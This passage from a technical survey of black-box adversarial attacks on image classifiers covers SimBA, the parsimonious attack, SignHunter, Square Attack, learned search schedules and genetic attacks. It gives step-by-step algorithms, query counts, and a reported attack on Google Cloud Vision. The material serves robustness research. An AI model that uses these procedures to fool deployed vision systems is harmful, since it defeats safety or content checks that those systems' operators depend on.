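The query column gives the number of iterations multiplied by three. Reusing old queries cut ZoVH's query count by a quarter, and the rest of its fourfold gain came from the averaged baseline and the curvature estimate. But when Qiu and colleagues used ZoVH to fine-tune a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, keeping one extra iteration of queries lowered the average accuracy from 72.3% to 70.3%. They attribute such losses to bias from old queries, which matters more as the optimisation nears its end.

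The attack test is too small to rank ZoVH among attacks on images. Its classifier has two layers and takes 784 input values, while Inception v3 takes about 340 times as many. Qiu and colleagues compared ZoVH only with general-purpose optimisers, not with the bandit attack or any other method designed for images. They set μ to 0.5, which keeps the error from reusing old losses small, and did not test reuse in an attack with the much smaller probes that NES uses on ImageNet.

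## Trial steps, corner search and sign estimation, 2019

The bandit attack keeps a running estimate of the gradient and uses its queries to improve it. Three attacks from 2019 work without such an estimate: they try a change to the image, query the model on the result, and keep the change if it moves the loss in the desired direction.

### SimBA

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, introduced SimBA, which works through a set of orthonormal directions, meaning vectors of length 1 that are all perpendicular to one another. The perturbation δ starts at zero, and the attack repeats these steps:

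1. Pick a direction u at random and remove it from the set.
2. Query x + δ + ηu. If the probability of the true class has fallen, add ηu to δ.
3. Otherwise query x + δ − ηu, and subtract ηu from δ if the probability has fallen.
4. If neither query lowered the probability, leave δ as it is.
5. Stop if the label has changed.

A targeted attack raises the target's probability instead. After T steps, δ is a sum of terms αₜuₜ, where each αₜ is η, −η or 0. The directions are perpendicular, so the cross terms in the squared length vanish:

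‖δ‖₂² = Σₜ αₜ² ≤ Tη²

Guo and colleagues used η = 0.2 on ImageNet. At that size, 100 accepted steps give a change of ℓ2 length 2, and 625 reach the common ℓ2 limit of 5. In general, an ℓ2 limit of ε allows (ε/η)² accepted steps. Each step lowers the loss by an amount proportional to η, so the total drop within the limit is proportional to ε²/η. Halving η doubles that drop but takes four times as many queries.

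### Pixels or cosine waves

The simplest set of directions is the individual colour values. Each accepted step then changes one colour of one pixel by 0.2, or 51 of the 255 brightness steps, so the perturbation consists of sparse, sharp dots.

The alternative uses the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves. In the notation of *QEBA*, a wave with frequencies j₁ and j₂ in an N × N colour channel has this value at row i₁ and column i₂:

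c · cos((i₁ + ½)j₁π/N) · cos((i₂ + ½)j₂π/N)

The constant c scales the wave to have norm 1, and equals 2/N when neither frequency is zero. The larger j is, the more rapidly the wave varies from pixel to pixel. SimBA-DCT, the version of the attack that uses these waves, starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and adds another 1/32 of them whenever it has tried all the waves available.

Each wave spreads its change over a whole channel, so for N = 224 and η = 0.2, no value moves by more than 0.0018, less than half a brightness step. If a service accepted only ordinary 8-bit image files, rounding would erase every wave and the attack would make no progress.

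The idea of searching low frequencies came from *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018). Random directions drawn from low frequencies were adversarial substantially more often than unrestricted random directions. A white-box Carlini–Wagner attack restricted to low frequencies still found near-optimal perturbations unless it was allowed too few of them.

The benefit could come from the low frequencies themselves or from the smaller search space. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) describes a way to separate these explanations using masks that keep only low, middle, high or randomly chosen cosine components. One setting keeps 18.3% of the components. Choosing components at random should give no benefit, as with random groups of pixels, so any benefit requires the gradient to be larger along the chosen components.

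Guo and colleagues tested SimBA on ResNet-50 and found that either adding or subtracting the step lowered the true class's probability for 98% of low-frequency waves but only 73% of pixel values. The waves also lowered it more on average. To first order, one of the two signs always works, so both fail only where curvature outweighs the slope. They report 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update. If the two signs are equally likely to be right, their percentages imply about 1.5 queries per accepted wave and 2.2 per accepted pixel change.

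The score-based attack *GSBAᴷ* (2025) still uses low-frequency search. It draws its noise from the lowest quarter of the frequencies along each axis, which is 9,408 dimensions for a 224 × 224 colour image.

### SimBA's query counts and its weakness

Guo and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images. Each cell gives the mean number of queries, the mean ℓ2 length of the change and the success rate.

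| Attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 28,174; 8.27; 85.4% | 20,614; 11.39; 98.7% |
| Bandit, both priors | 5,251; 5.00; 80.5% | – |
| SimBA, pixels | 1,665; 3.98; 98.6% | 7,899; 9.53; 100% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1,283; 3.06; 97.8% | 8,824; 7.04; 96.5% |

The median untargeted attack took 944 queries with pixels and 582 with waves. In targeted attacks, waves had a lower median than pixels (4,854 queries against 7,038) but a higher mean, because a few images took very many queries and some had no solution among the waves tried. On CIFAR-10, where images are small, waves gave no advantage.

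The untargeted comparison overstates SimBA's advantage. Guo and colleagues ran the bandit attack with its default settings and got a mean of 5,251 queries, whereas Ilyas and colleagues had measured 993 on the same type of network under ℓ2, with fewer failures. SimBA's perturbations also had no fixed limit on their ℓ2 length, while the bandit attack's had to stay within 5.

Andriushchenko and colleagues later imposed the limit of 5 on both SimBA-DCT and the bandit attack. On ResNet-50, SimBA-DCT needed fewer queries (582 against 939) but failed on more of the images (12.7% against 6.8%). The norm limit may explain the higher failure rate. With η = 0.2, SimBA-DCT reaches the limit after 625 accepted steps, or roughly 950 queries, and can't use the rest of its 10,000. An η of about 0.06 would spread the steps over all 10,000 queries and, if the slopes stayed constant and the extra directions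 were as steep, would triple the drop in the loss.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also object that SimBA cannot undo a poor step. Guo and colleagues chose perpendicular directions, without repeats, so that no step would cancel another, but this also prevents later steps from reversing a change that has become harmful, even if the slope along that direction has changed sign. A nearly useless step also lengthens the perturbation as much as a good one. For the toy gradient (0.20, −0.001, 0.05), a step on the second value gains 1/200 as much as a step on the first.

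Guo and colleagues tested SimBA on a real service, Google Cloud Vision, using 50 images. The attack lowered the highest score among each image's original top three labels until all three disappeared. It succeeded on about 70% of the images within 5,000 queries, which cost $7.50 at the time. A label-only attack that also used low frequencies succeeded on 25%.

### Why the best perturbation sits at a corner

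The other two attacks are designed for the ℓ∞ norm and raise the cross-entropy loss, written f here. For a small change δ and a gradient g,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that maximising the right-hand side inside the ℓ∞ ball is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Such a problem always has a solution at a corner of the allowed region. Here a full sign step reaches that corner, where δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ) for every i.

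A network's loss is not linear, so the argument is only approximate. To support it, Moon and colleagues ran white-box PGD to convergence on a robust CIFAR-10 network and found that most of the perturbation's values were +ε or −ε. They found similar results on ImageNet. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because PGD's sign steps push each value outwards until clipping stops it, unless the gradient changes sign on the way.

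If corners are good enough, the attacker only has to choose between +ε and −ε for each value. An image with d values has 2^d corners, so the attack needs a way to find a good one with few queries.

### The parsimonious attack

Moon and colleagues rewrite the choice as one of selecting a set. Let S contain the positions that receive +ε, while all others receive −ε. The objective is then

F(S) = f(x + ε·Σ_{i∈S} eᵢ − ε·Σ_{i∉S} eᵢ)

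where eᵢ is 1 at position i and 0 elsewhere. Adding a position to S changes its perturbation from −ε to +ε, and the resulting change in F is its marginal gain.

Greedy algorithms work provably well when F is submodular, which means that the gain from adding an element never grows as the set gets larger. F is not submodular. Moon and colleagues give a counterexample with two input values, in which adding the second raises the loss by 0.57 if the first is absent and by 1.43 if it is present. They prove an approximation bound that allows for violations of submodularity, but the allowance grows with the number of pairs of elements, so the bound can guarantee nothing for a large image. The experimental evidence is stronger. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, greedy insertion reached about the same loss as white-box PGD, and alternating insertion with deletion reached slightly more.

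Plain greedy insertion would query every remaining element before each addition. The attack uses a lazy version:

1. Query the gain of each element outside S and sort the elements by gain.
2. Take the element with the highest recorded gain and query its gain again, given the current S.
3. If the new gain still exceeds the next recorded one, add the element to S, or stop if the gain is not positive.
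4. Otherwise put the element back with its new gain and return to step 2.

Suppose the recorded gains of A, B and C are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. The attack adds A, then queries B again and finds that its gain has dropped to 0.4. That still exceeds 0.2, so the attack adds B without querying C. If F were submodular, C's gain could not have risen since it was last measured. F is not submodular, so C may now have the larger gain, and the attack would miss it.

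Lazy deletion then goes through S in the same way, dropping elements whose removal raises the loss. The attack keeps S or its complement, whichever gives the higher loss.

Each element is at first a square block in one colour channel. For ImageNet, the attack works on a 256 × 256 grid, which it enlarges to 299 × 299, and starts with 32 × 32 blocks, giving 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 elements. It processes these in batches of 64 so that it can improve the image before measuring all of them. After a pass of insertion and deletion, it splits each block into four with the same sign and repeats the search. A pass takes at least one query per block, so the passes at block sizes 32, 16, 8 and 4 take at least 192, 768, 3,072 and 12,288 queries. A budget of 10,000 queries therefore runs out before the attack reaches single pixels.

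The table shows each attack's success rate and mean number of queries in four tests. The first three tests use Inception v3, and the last uses a robust CIFAR-10 network.

| Test (query budget) | NES | Bandit | Parsimonious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, ε = 0.05 (10,000) | 80.3%, 1,660 | 94.9%, 1,030 | 98.5%, 722 |
| Untargeted, ε = 0.01 (10,000) | 48.2%, 3,598 | 72.4%, 2,318 | 81.3%, 2,141 |
| Targeted, ε = 0.05 (100,000) | 99.7%, 16,284 | 92.3%, 26,421 | 99.9%, 7,485 |
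| Untargeted, ε = 8/255 (20,000) | 29.5%, 2,872 | 38.6%, 1,877 | 48.0%, 1,261 |

On the images that NES attacked successfully in the first test, the parsimonious attack averaged 376 queries and the bandit attack averaged 603. The parsimonious attack's only setting is the initial block size, and its results changed little between sizes of 32, 64 and 128.

The main weakness is the fixed grid. The attack can't place a block across two grid squares, and it can change a smaller area only after working through all the larger blocks. The method is also hard to adapt to ℓ2, where one limit applies to the combined size of all the changes.

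### SignHunter

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, search the same corners with a simpler rule. Their attack, SignHunter, starts from a list s of d signs and queries x + εs. It reverses all the signs and keeps the reversal if the loss is at least as high as before. It then does the same for each half of the list, each quarter and so on, down to single signs.

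This works because, to first order, the loss rises by ε·Σᵢ sᵢgᵢ, a sum in which each sign affects only its own term. Take the gradient

g = (4, 3, −1, 2, −5, −2, 1, −3)

and start with eight plus signs. The best possible sum is 21, the total of the absolute values.

| Query | Signs reversed | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | −1 | starting point |
| 2 | all eight | 1 | keep |
| 3 | values 1–4 | 17 | keep |
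| 4 | values 5–8 | −1 | undo |
| 5–8 | each pair in turn | 3, 15, 3, 13 | undo all |
| 9–10 | values 1 and 2, singly | 9, 11 | undo both |
| 11 | value 3 | 19 | keep |
| 12–14 | values 4, 5 and 6, singly | 15, 9, 15 | undo all |
| 15 | value 7 | 21 | keep |
| 16 | value 8 | 15 | undo |

The search ends with the correct signs, (+, +, −, +, −, −, +, −). Reversing one value at a time from the start would have needed nine queries, but it would have been at −1 after three, when SignHunter was at 17. The example favours SignHunter because neighbouring entries mostly share a sign. With a gradient of (3, −3, 3, −3, 3, −3, 3, −3), every block of more than one value sums to zero, so the first eight queries bring no improvement.

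After about 2d queries, the search has reversed each value individually. If the loss were linear, the search would have found the sign of every gradient component by then and would match the white-box fast gradient sign method. For Inception v3, this would take more than half a million queries. A budget of 10,000 runs out while the search is still reversing blocks of 33 values.

Under the ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, SignHunter failed on 2% of 1,000 ImageNet images and averaged 579 queries, while the bandit attack failed on 7% and averaged 1,010. SignHunter succeeded on every image against an ordinary MNIST network at ε = 0.3. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly report an average of 12 queries on MNIST in the published version, *Sign Bits Are All You Need for Black-Box Attacks* (2020).

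Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also claim 3.8 times fewer failures and 2.5 times fewer queries than earlier attacks combined, averaged over three data sets and both norms. Part of this advantage probably comes from poor tuning of the earlier attacks. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tuned them on an artificial concave loss, and the bandit attack then failed on 95% of images against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at ε = 12/255. In Moon and colleagues' tests, the bandit attack did much better against a robust network at a smaller ε, though with twice the query budget.

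Two public challenges provide a cleaner test. Their organisers trained robust models for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and invited black-box attacks on them. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly allowed 5,000 queries per image on 10,000 test images. The table gives each model's robust accuracy, with the standings from February 2019.

| Challenge | Best earlier black-box entry | SignHunter | Best white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
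| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 92.76% | 91.47% | 88.56% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 63.39% | 47.16% | 44.71% |

Successful attacks averaged 233 queries on MNIST and 569 on CIFAR-10. The earlier entries were transfer attacks, so the large gain on CIFAR-10 mainly reflects the advantage of query access.

SignHunter's main weakness is the ℓ2 norm, under which it failed on 23% of the ImageNet images, compared with 11% for the bandit attack. SignHunter changes every value by the same amount, which is only 0.0097 for ε = 5 on Inception v3. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that it searches only the corners of a small box inside the ℓ2 ball, so it can't concentrate a large change on a few pixels.

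On small images, SignHunter also has trouble when it finishes a pass and restarts from the image it has found. Reversing a sign then moves a value from x + ε back to x instead of x − ε, so the search leaves the corners. On the MNIST challenge, the loss dipped after every pass of roughly 1,570 queries. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly suggested doubling the step to 2ε but did not test this.

### What one query buys

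| Attack | Image queried | When the image changes |
|---|---|---|
| NES | current image plus a tiny random probe | after a batch of 50 or 100 queries |
| SimBA | current image moved by 0.2 along one direction | at once, if the loss improves |
| Parsimonious | a corner with one block reversed | after measuring a batch of 64 blocks |
| SignHunter | a corner with one block reversed | at once, if the loss improves |

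NES measures slopes with queries so close to the current image that they are unlikely to be adversarial. In the two corner searches, every query uses the full ε and may end the attack. The larger steps also make rounding matter little, and the searches measure the actual change in loss, including the effect of curvature.

None of this gives these methods more information about a gradient without structure. Suppose every entry has size a and a random sign. The signed sum of a block of b entries then has an average magnitude of about 0.8a√b. Once SignHunter has tested all Q blocks of one size, using about 2Q queries, it has achieved 0.8√(Q/d) of the best possible gain. A single sign step from Q dense random directions uses the same number of queries and achieves the same share, 10.9% for 10,000 queries. After n queries, SimBA's perturbation has an expected cosine of about 0.65√(n/d) with a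 constant gradient, slightly below the 0.71√(n/d) of a two-sided Gaussian estimate.

The gain depends on neighbouring slopes sharing a sign, which the tiling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues indicate they tend to do. If the slopes of all 33 values in a block share a sign, reversing the block changes the loss about seven times as much as it would if the signs were random. The bandit attack also uses this pattern, but it has to learn each tile's slope through small random probes.

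Of the two corner searches, SignHunter seems to use its queries better. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured a mean of 471 queries and a 1.0% failure rate for it on Inception v3. For the parsimonious attack they list 722 queries and 1.5%, taken from Moon and colleagues' own experiment. The parsimonious attack's lazy greedy search usually queries a block twice before accepting it, once to record its gain and once to confirm it. The second query helps only where blocks interact, which they would not do if the loss were linear. Both attacks fix the positions of their blocks in advance, a restriction that Square Attack dropped by placing its squares at random.

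## Square Attack and random search, 2019 to 2021

Square Attack proposes one random change per query and keeps it only if the loss falls. It does not estimate a gradient or follow a fixed order of directions or blocks. This method, random search, goes back to Rastrigin in 1963. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute the attack's efficiency mainly to the kind of change it proposes, a square of uniform colour at a random position.

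### The ℓ∞ attack step by step

The attack lowers the margin loss as follows:

1. Add vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, to the original image. Each stripe gets +ε or −ε at random in each of the three colour channels. Clip the result to valid pixel values, query it and record its loss.
2. Read the current side length h from a fixed schedule.
3. Pick a random position for an h × h square inside the image, and a random sign for each colour channel.
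4. Add 2ε times the channel's sign to every value in the square. Then clip each value to within ε of its original, and to between 0 and 1.
5. Query the new image. Keep it if its loss is below the lowest so far, and otherwise discard it.
6. Stop if the loss is negative or the budget has run out. Otherwise return to step 2.

A change of 2ε moves a value from one end of its allowed range to the other. Suppose a value was 0.40 in the original image, ε is 0.05 and the stripes have moved it to 0.45. Subtracting 2ε gives 0.35, while adding 2ε gives 0.55, which is clipped back to 0.45. Each proposal therefore shifts the original pixels in its square by one of eight colour offsets, and the image stays at a corner of the ℓ∞ ball, except for values too close to 0 or 1 to move by the full ε.

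The published pseudocode compares the first proposal's loss with that of the clean image, not the striped one. This is probably a mistake, because it would let the attack accept a square that undoes some of the stripes' effect.

The only free setting is p, the fraction of the image that each of the first squares covers, which is 0.05 for untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet. For an image w pixels wide, the side length h of a square is √(p·w²), rounded to the nearest whole number. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the attack halves p eight times. The table gives h for an image 299 pixels wide, and the last column gives the average number of squares that land on each pixel at that value of h.

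| From iteration | p | h (pixels) | Squares per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 67 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 47 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 1.25% | 33 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 0.63% | 24 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.31% | 17 | 3.2 |
| 2,000 | 0.16% | 12 | 3.2 |
| 4,000 | 0.078% | 8 | 1.4 |
| 6,000 | 0.039% | 6 | 0.8 |
| 8,000 | 0.020% | 4 | 0.4 |

Most attacks end long before the squares become small. The median successful attack on Inception v3 takes 24 queries, by which point the squares are still 47 pixels wide. For other query budgets, the attack stretches or compresses the schedule in proportion.

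In Square Attack, a 67-pixel square can go in 233² = 54,289 places, whereas the parsimonious attack's first grid has 64. The drawback is that Square Attack keeps no record of which places it has left untested and makes no later use of rejected proposals.

### Moving perturbation from one window to another

Once the perturbation reaches its ℓ2 limit, the attacker can't enlarge it in one part of the image without shrinking it elsewhere. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore designed each proposal to move perturbation from one square window to another.

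The new change also has a different shape. White-box ℓ2 perturbations tend to change a few pixels a lot and most pixels very little, so the attack uses a pattern with two peaks of opposite sign, one in each half of the window. In an 8-pixel window, the values at distances of 0 to 4 pixels from a peak are 1.46, 0.46, 0.21, 0.10 and 0.04. The two peak pixels account for nearly half of the pattern's squared length.

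The attack starts from a 5 × 5 grid of such patterns, scaled to a total length of ε. Each iteration then does the following:

1. Pick two random h × h windows, W₁ and W₂.
2. In each colour channel, scale the current perturbation inside W₁ to length 1 and add the two-peaked pattern, also of length 1, with a random sign.
3. Set the perturbation in W₂ to zero.
4. Rescale the new content of W₁ so that its length equals the combined length that W₁ and W₂ had before, plus a share of any allowance that clipping has left unused.
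5. Clip to valid pixel values, query, and keep the result if the loss falls.

If W₁ and W₂ don't overlap and the perturbation in one channel has length 0.3 in W₁ and 0.4 in W₂, its length in W₁ becomes √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. Squared lengths add, so the total length stays at ε before clipping. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove this in general.

### Why squares suit convolutional filters

The first layer of a convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and a filter of s × s weights produces one output from each s × s patch of pixels. An attacker who may change only k pixels can change an output by the largest possible amount only by changing every pixel in its patch. The most useful shape for the k pixels is therefore the one that contains the largest number of whole patches.

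An a × b rectangle contains (a − s + 1)(b − s + 1) patches of size s × s, the size of the filter. With 3 × 3 filters and 36 pixels, a 6 × 6 square contains 16 patches, a 4 × 9 rectangle 14, a 3 × 12 rectangle 10 and a 2 × 18 rectangle none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of pixels k, the shape containing the most patches is always a square, or as close to one as k allows.

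This argument supports compact shapes but gives little support for uniform colour. The bound assumes that every change has the same sign as the filter weight it meets. A filter that detects edges typically has weights that sum to zero, so it doesn't respond inside a uniform square, only along its border. The argument also covers only the first layer. As a check, Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked three networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters read pixels that are spaced apart. The attack still succeeded on every image, with means of 48 to 86 queries, so it doesn't seem to depend closely on the filter geometry.

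The argument for uniform colour in Square Attack depends, like the corner searches, on neighbouring slopes having the same sign. If all the slopes in a square 24 pixels wide had the same size and sign, changing every pixel in the same direction would move the loss about 30 times as much, on average, as choosing each pixel's direction independently at random. Real gradients lie somewhere between this case and pure noise.

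### The convergence result and the assumption that fails

Andriushchenko and colleagues also analyse random search as an optimiser. Suppose the gradient of the loss changes by at most A per unit of distance. A step δ then changes the loss by at most ∇L · δ + (A/2)‖δ‖². If the steps average to zero, keeping only those that lower the loss yields an expected drop of at least

½ · E|∇L · δ| − (A/2) · E‖δ‖²

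per query. For this to guarantee progress, the steps must not be too long, and they must have some overlap with every possible gradient. With a step scale γₜ, the two assumptions are

E‖δ‖² ≤ C·γₜ²  and  E|v · δ| ≥ c·γₜ·‖v‖ for every direction v

where C and c are positive constants. Setting γₜ = γ/√T for a run of T steps, the smallest expected gradient length along the way is at most

2/(cγ√T) · [L(x₀) − E L(x_T₊₁) + γ²CA/2]

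This bound halves when the number of steps quadruples. The search therefore approaches a point where the loss is flat, which may not be an adversarial example.

The second assumption fails for the squares that the ℓ∞ attack uses. If the gradient's entries have equal magnitude and their signs alternate like a chessboard, every uniform square with an even side covers equally many plus and minus signs, so adding it doesn't change the loss to first order, however large the gradient is. The published counterexample uses the pattern (−1)^(kl) for row k and column l, which is another error, because its entries sum to 2 over every 2 × 2 window. The chessboard pattern (−1)^(k+l) gives the required sum of zero.

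Both assumptions hold for a variant that draws a separate sign for every value in the square. On ResNet-50, that variant needed 153 queries on average, compared with 73 for the actual attack, so the proof covers the slower method. The proof also leaves out the projection onto the ε-ball and assumes a smooth loss, which excludes networks built from piecewise-linear units.

### Query counts on ImageNet

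Andriushchenko and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 images with ε = 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Each cell gives the failure rate, then the mean and median number of queries over successful attacks. The results for the parsimonious attack come from that attack's own paper.

| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, both priors | 3.4%; 957; 218 | 1.4%; 727; 136 | 2.0%; 394; 36 |
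| Parsimonious | 1.5%; 722; 237 | – | – |
| SignHunter | 1.0%; 471; 95 | 0.1%; 129; 39 | 0.3%; 95; 43 |
| Square Attack | 0.3%; 197; 24 | 0.0%; 73; 11 | 0.0%; 31; 1 |

Square Attack has the fewest failures and the lowest mean query counts. The means cover only successful attacks, which usually favors methods that fail more often, so they understate Square Attack's advantage. On VGG-16, the median of 1 query means that the stripes alone fool the network on at least half of the images. Wang (2022) repeated the test in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* and got similar means of 217, 78 and 31 queries.

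The bandit figures are better than those in *Prior Convictions* because Andriushchenko and colleagues found and fixed a bug in the released code. When choosing which images to attack, the code ran the network on inputs that had not been standardised as they were in training, so some of the images it attacked were the wrong ones. On VGG-16 under ℓ2, the fix lowered the bandit attack's failure rate from 17.2% to 10.2%, which removes much of its unexpected deficit against NES.

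Perturbations are visible at ε = 0.05. At ε = 4/255, less than a third of that size, Square Attack still failed on only 0.3% of images against ResNet-50 and 5.4% against Inception v3, but its mean query count on ResNet-50 rose ninefold to 652.

The main advantage of Square Attack's ℓ2 version is its lower failure rate. It failed on 0.7% of images on ResNet-50 and 0.8% on VGG-16, compared with 6.8% and 10.2% for the bandit attack. The gap was narrower on Inception v3, at 7.1% against 9.8%. SimBA-DCT's near-twofold disadvantage on jointly solved images appeared on ResNet-50 and VGG-16 as well as Inception v3.

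### Targeted attacks

For targeted attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the margin loss with the cross-entropy of the target class, because the margin loss needed more queries. They suspect that with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the highest-scoring rival class keeps changing, so successive squares lower the scores of different rivals and partly cancel each other out. The cross-entropy depends on all the classes at once.

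The next table is for Inception v3 with random targets. The ℓ∞ budget was 100,000 queries and the ℓ2 budget 60,000.

| Norm and attack | Failure rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, bandit | 7.5% | 25,341 | 18,053 |
| ℓ∞, SignHunter | 1.1% | 8,814 | 5,481 |
| ℓ∞, parsimonious | 0.0% | 7,184 | 5,116 |
| ℓ∞, Square Attack | 0.0% | 4,584 | 2,859 |
| ℓ2, bandit | 24.5% | 20,489 | 17,122 |
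| ℓ2, SimBA-DCT | 25.5% | 30,576 | 30,180 |
| ℓ2, Square Attack | 33.5% | 19,794 | 15,946 |

Under ℓ2, Square Attack has the lowest mean query count but the most failures. If each failure counts as 60,000 queries, Square Attack's mean is about 33,300, slightly higher than the bandit attack's mean of about 30,200. This test used only 200 images.

### Stripes, squares and the schedule

Andriushchenko and colleagues changed one part of the ℓ∞ Square Attack at a time and tested each variant on ResNet-50. Every variant succeeded on all the images, so the mean query counts can be compared directly.

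| Pixels changed | Random signs | Start | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | one per value | random noise | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered | one per value | vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | one per channel | vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | one per value | vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | one in total | vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle | one per channel | vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
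| Square | one per channel | random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | one per channel | horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Square | one per channel | vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Grouping the changed pixels into a square accounts for most of the reduction in queries, cutting the mean from 339 to 73. Using the same sign throughout each channel halves the mean for squares but reduces it by only 15% for scattered pixels, as one would expect if gradients agree only between neighbouring pixels. Rectangles needed a mean of 93 queries, compared with 73 for squares, but their sides were random, so their area varied too and the difference may not be due to shape alone.

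Starting from stripes helps mostly on easy images, cutting the median number of queries from 26 to 11 but the mean only from 91 to 73. The mean varied by about 2 queries over ten runs with different random seeds, so these improvements are real, but the difference between two other starts, which averaged 90 and 91 queries, is within that variation. The start matters little for the ℓ2 attack, which averaged 616 queries from the grid of patterns and between 655 and 696 from stripes or noise.

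In this experiment, Andriushchenko and colleagues varied the starting value of p from 0.0125 to 0.4, but not the times at which p halves. The attack never failed and always averaged under 140 queries. Wang tried other halving times and found that halving much earlier raised the mean on Inception v3 from 218 to 272 queries. A smaller change to the halving times lowered the mean on ResNet-50 from 78 to 74 and raised it on Inception v3 to 236. What Wang calls the original schedule includes an extra halving at iteration 500 that the Square Attack paper does not list, and which may come from the released code.

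Wang also placed several squares per query. Using two squares raised the mean query count on Inception v3 from 218 to 225, and using sixteen raised it to 431, probably because the attack must accept or reject all the squares together, so harmful squares can offset helpful ones.

### Learning the sampling distribution

Because the schedule depends on the query budget, a run with a budget of 500 queries differs from the first 500 queries of a run with a budget of 5,000. AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks for measuring robustness, includes Square Attack with p starting at 0.8 and a budget of 5,000 queries, but halves p at the query counts meant for a budget of 10,000.

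Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021), in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the fixed schedule with two small neural networks. One chooses the size of the next square from the share of the budget used so far and the recent success rate of proposals. The other sets the probability of each of the eight colours from that colour's recent success. The squares' positions remain uniformly random.

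Yatsura and colleagues trained both networks on a single robust CIFAR-10 classifier whose gradients they could compute, using 1,000 images and attacks of 1,000 queries. Backpropagating through a whole attack would give very noisy gradients, so they trained the networks to make each proposal lower the margin as much as possible, ignoring later effects. The trained attack needs only scores from its targets.

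They then attacked 16 other robust CIFAR-10 classifiers. The learned attack lowered robust accuracy by an average of 4.3 percentage points more than the better of the two fixed schedules at 500 queries, 3.9 at 1,000, 1.6 at 2,500 and 0.4 at 5,000. The table gives the robust accuracy of one of those classifiers after each version of the attack.

| Square sizes | Colours | 500 queries | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
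|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original schedule | uniform | 80.6% | 76.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Original schedule | learned | 81.0% | 76.4% | 69.9% | 67.2% |
| AutoAttack schedule | uniform | 80.0% | 76.8% | 72.2% | 69.2% |
| Learned | uniform | 76.9% | 73.7% | 69.8% | 67.6% |
| Learned | learned | 76.9% | 73.4% | 69.0% | 67.2% |

Almost all of the gain at small budgets comes from the learned square sizes. By 5,000 queries they have no advantage over the original schedule, and the learned colours add 0.3 or 0.4 points. Unlike a fixed schedule, the size network shrinks the squares more slowly when many proposals succeed. On one model, the colour network picked black and white about 18% of the time each, compared with 12.5% under uniform choice. Using only black and white would still be a mistake, because the variant that did this, by giving all three channels the same sign, took 129 queries in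 the ablation above.

The same two networks, still trained only on CIFAR-10, also improved the attack on ordinary ImageNet classifiers at ε = 0.05. With 500 queries, ResNet-50 had 8.8% robust accuracy against the original Square Attack and 2.9% against the learned one. On Inception v3, the learned attack was slightly worse from 2,500 queries on. Gains were largest in targeted attacks, where ResNet-50 had 34.4% robust accuracy after 5,000 queries of the original attack and 12.1% after 5,000 of the learned one. Part of that gap may come from the original's starting p of 0.01, which Andriushchenko and colleagues had used with a budget of 100,000 queries.

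### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary algorithms also need only function values. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses a genetic algorithm for targeted ℓ∞ attacks. It keeps a population of perturbed images and scores each by log p_t − log(1 − p_t), where p_t is the target class's probability. The highest-scoring image passes unchanged into the next generation. To make each of the other images, the algorithm picks two parents, favouring high scores, and takes each pixel value from one or the other. It then adds random noise to some values and clips the result.

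The printed rule takes a share f₁/(f₁ + f₂) of the values from the first parent, where f₁ and f₂ are the parents' scores. These scores are negative until the target's probability passes one half, and until then the rule takes more values from the weaker parent. With scores of −10 and −8, the first parent supplies 56% of the values despite its lower score.

Alzantot and colleagues report that GenAttack needed 237 times fewer queries than ZOO on Inception v3. If their ZOO runs took about the 2.2 million queries that Tu and colleagues measured, GenAttack needed roughly 9,400, which is close to the number for NES. Because GenAttack never estimates a gradient, it also worked against defences that hide the gradient behind random or non-differentiable image transformations.

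Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack*, tested general-purpose evolution strategies on tiled perturbations. In their continuous version, the perturbation is ε·tanh(τ), which stays inside the ℓ∞ ball for any τ. In the discrete version, the strategy learns the probability of choosing +ε over −ε for each tile. In both versions, the parameters must go to infinity to converge on the best corner of the ball, so Meunier et al. favoured methods that can increase their step size quickly.

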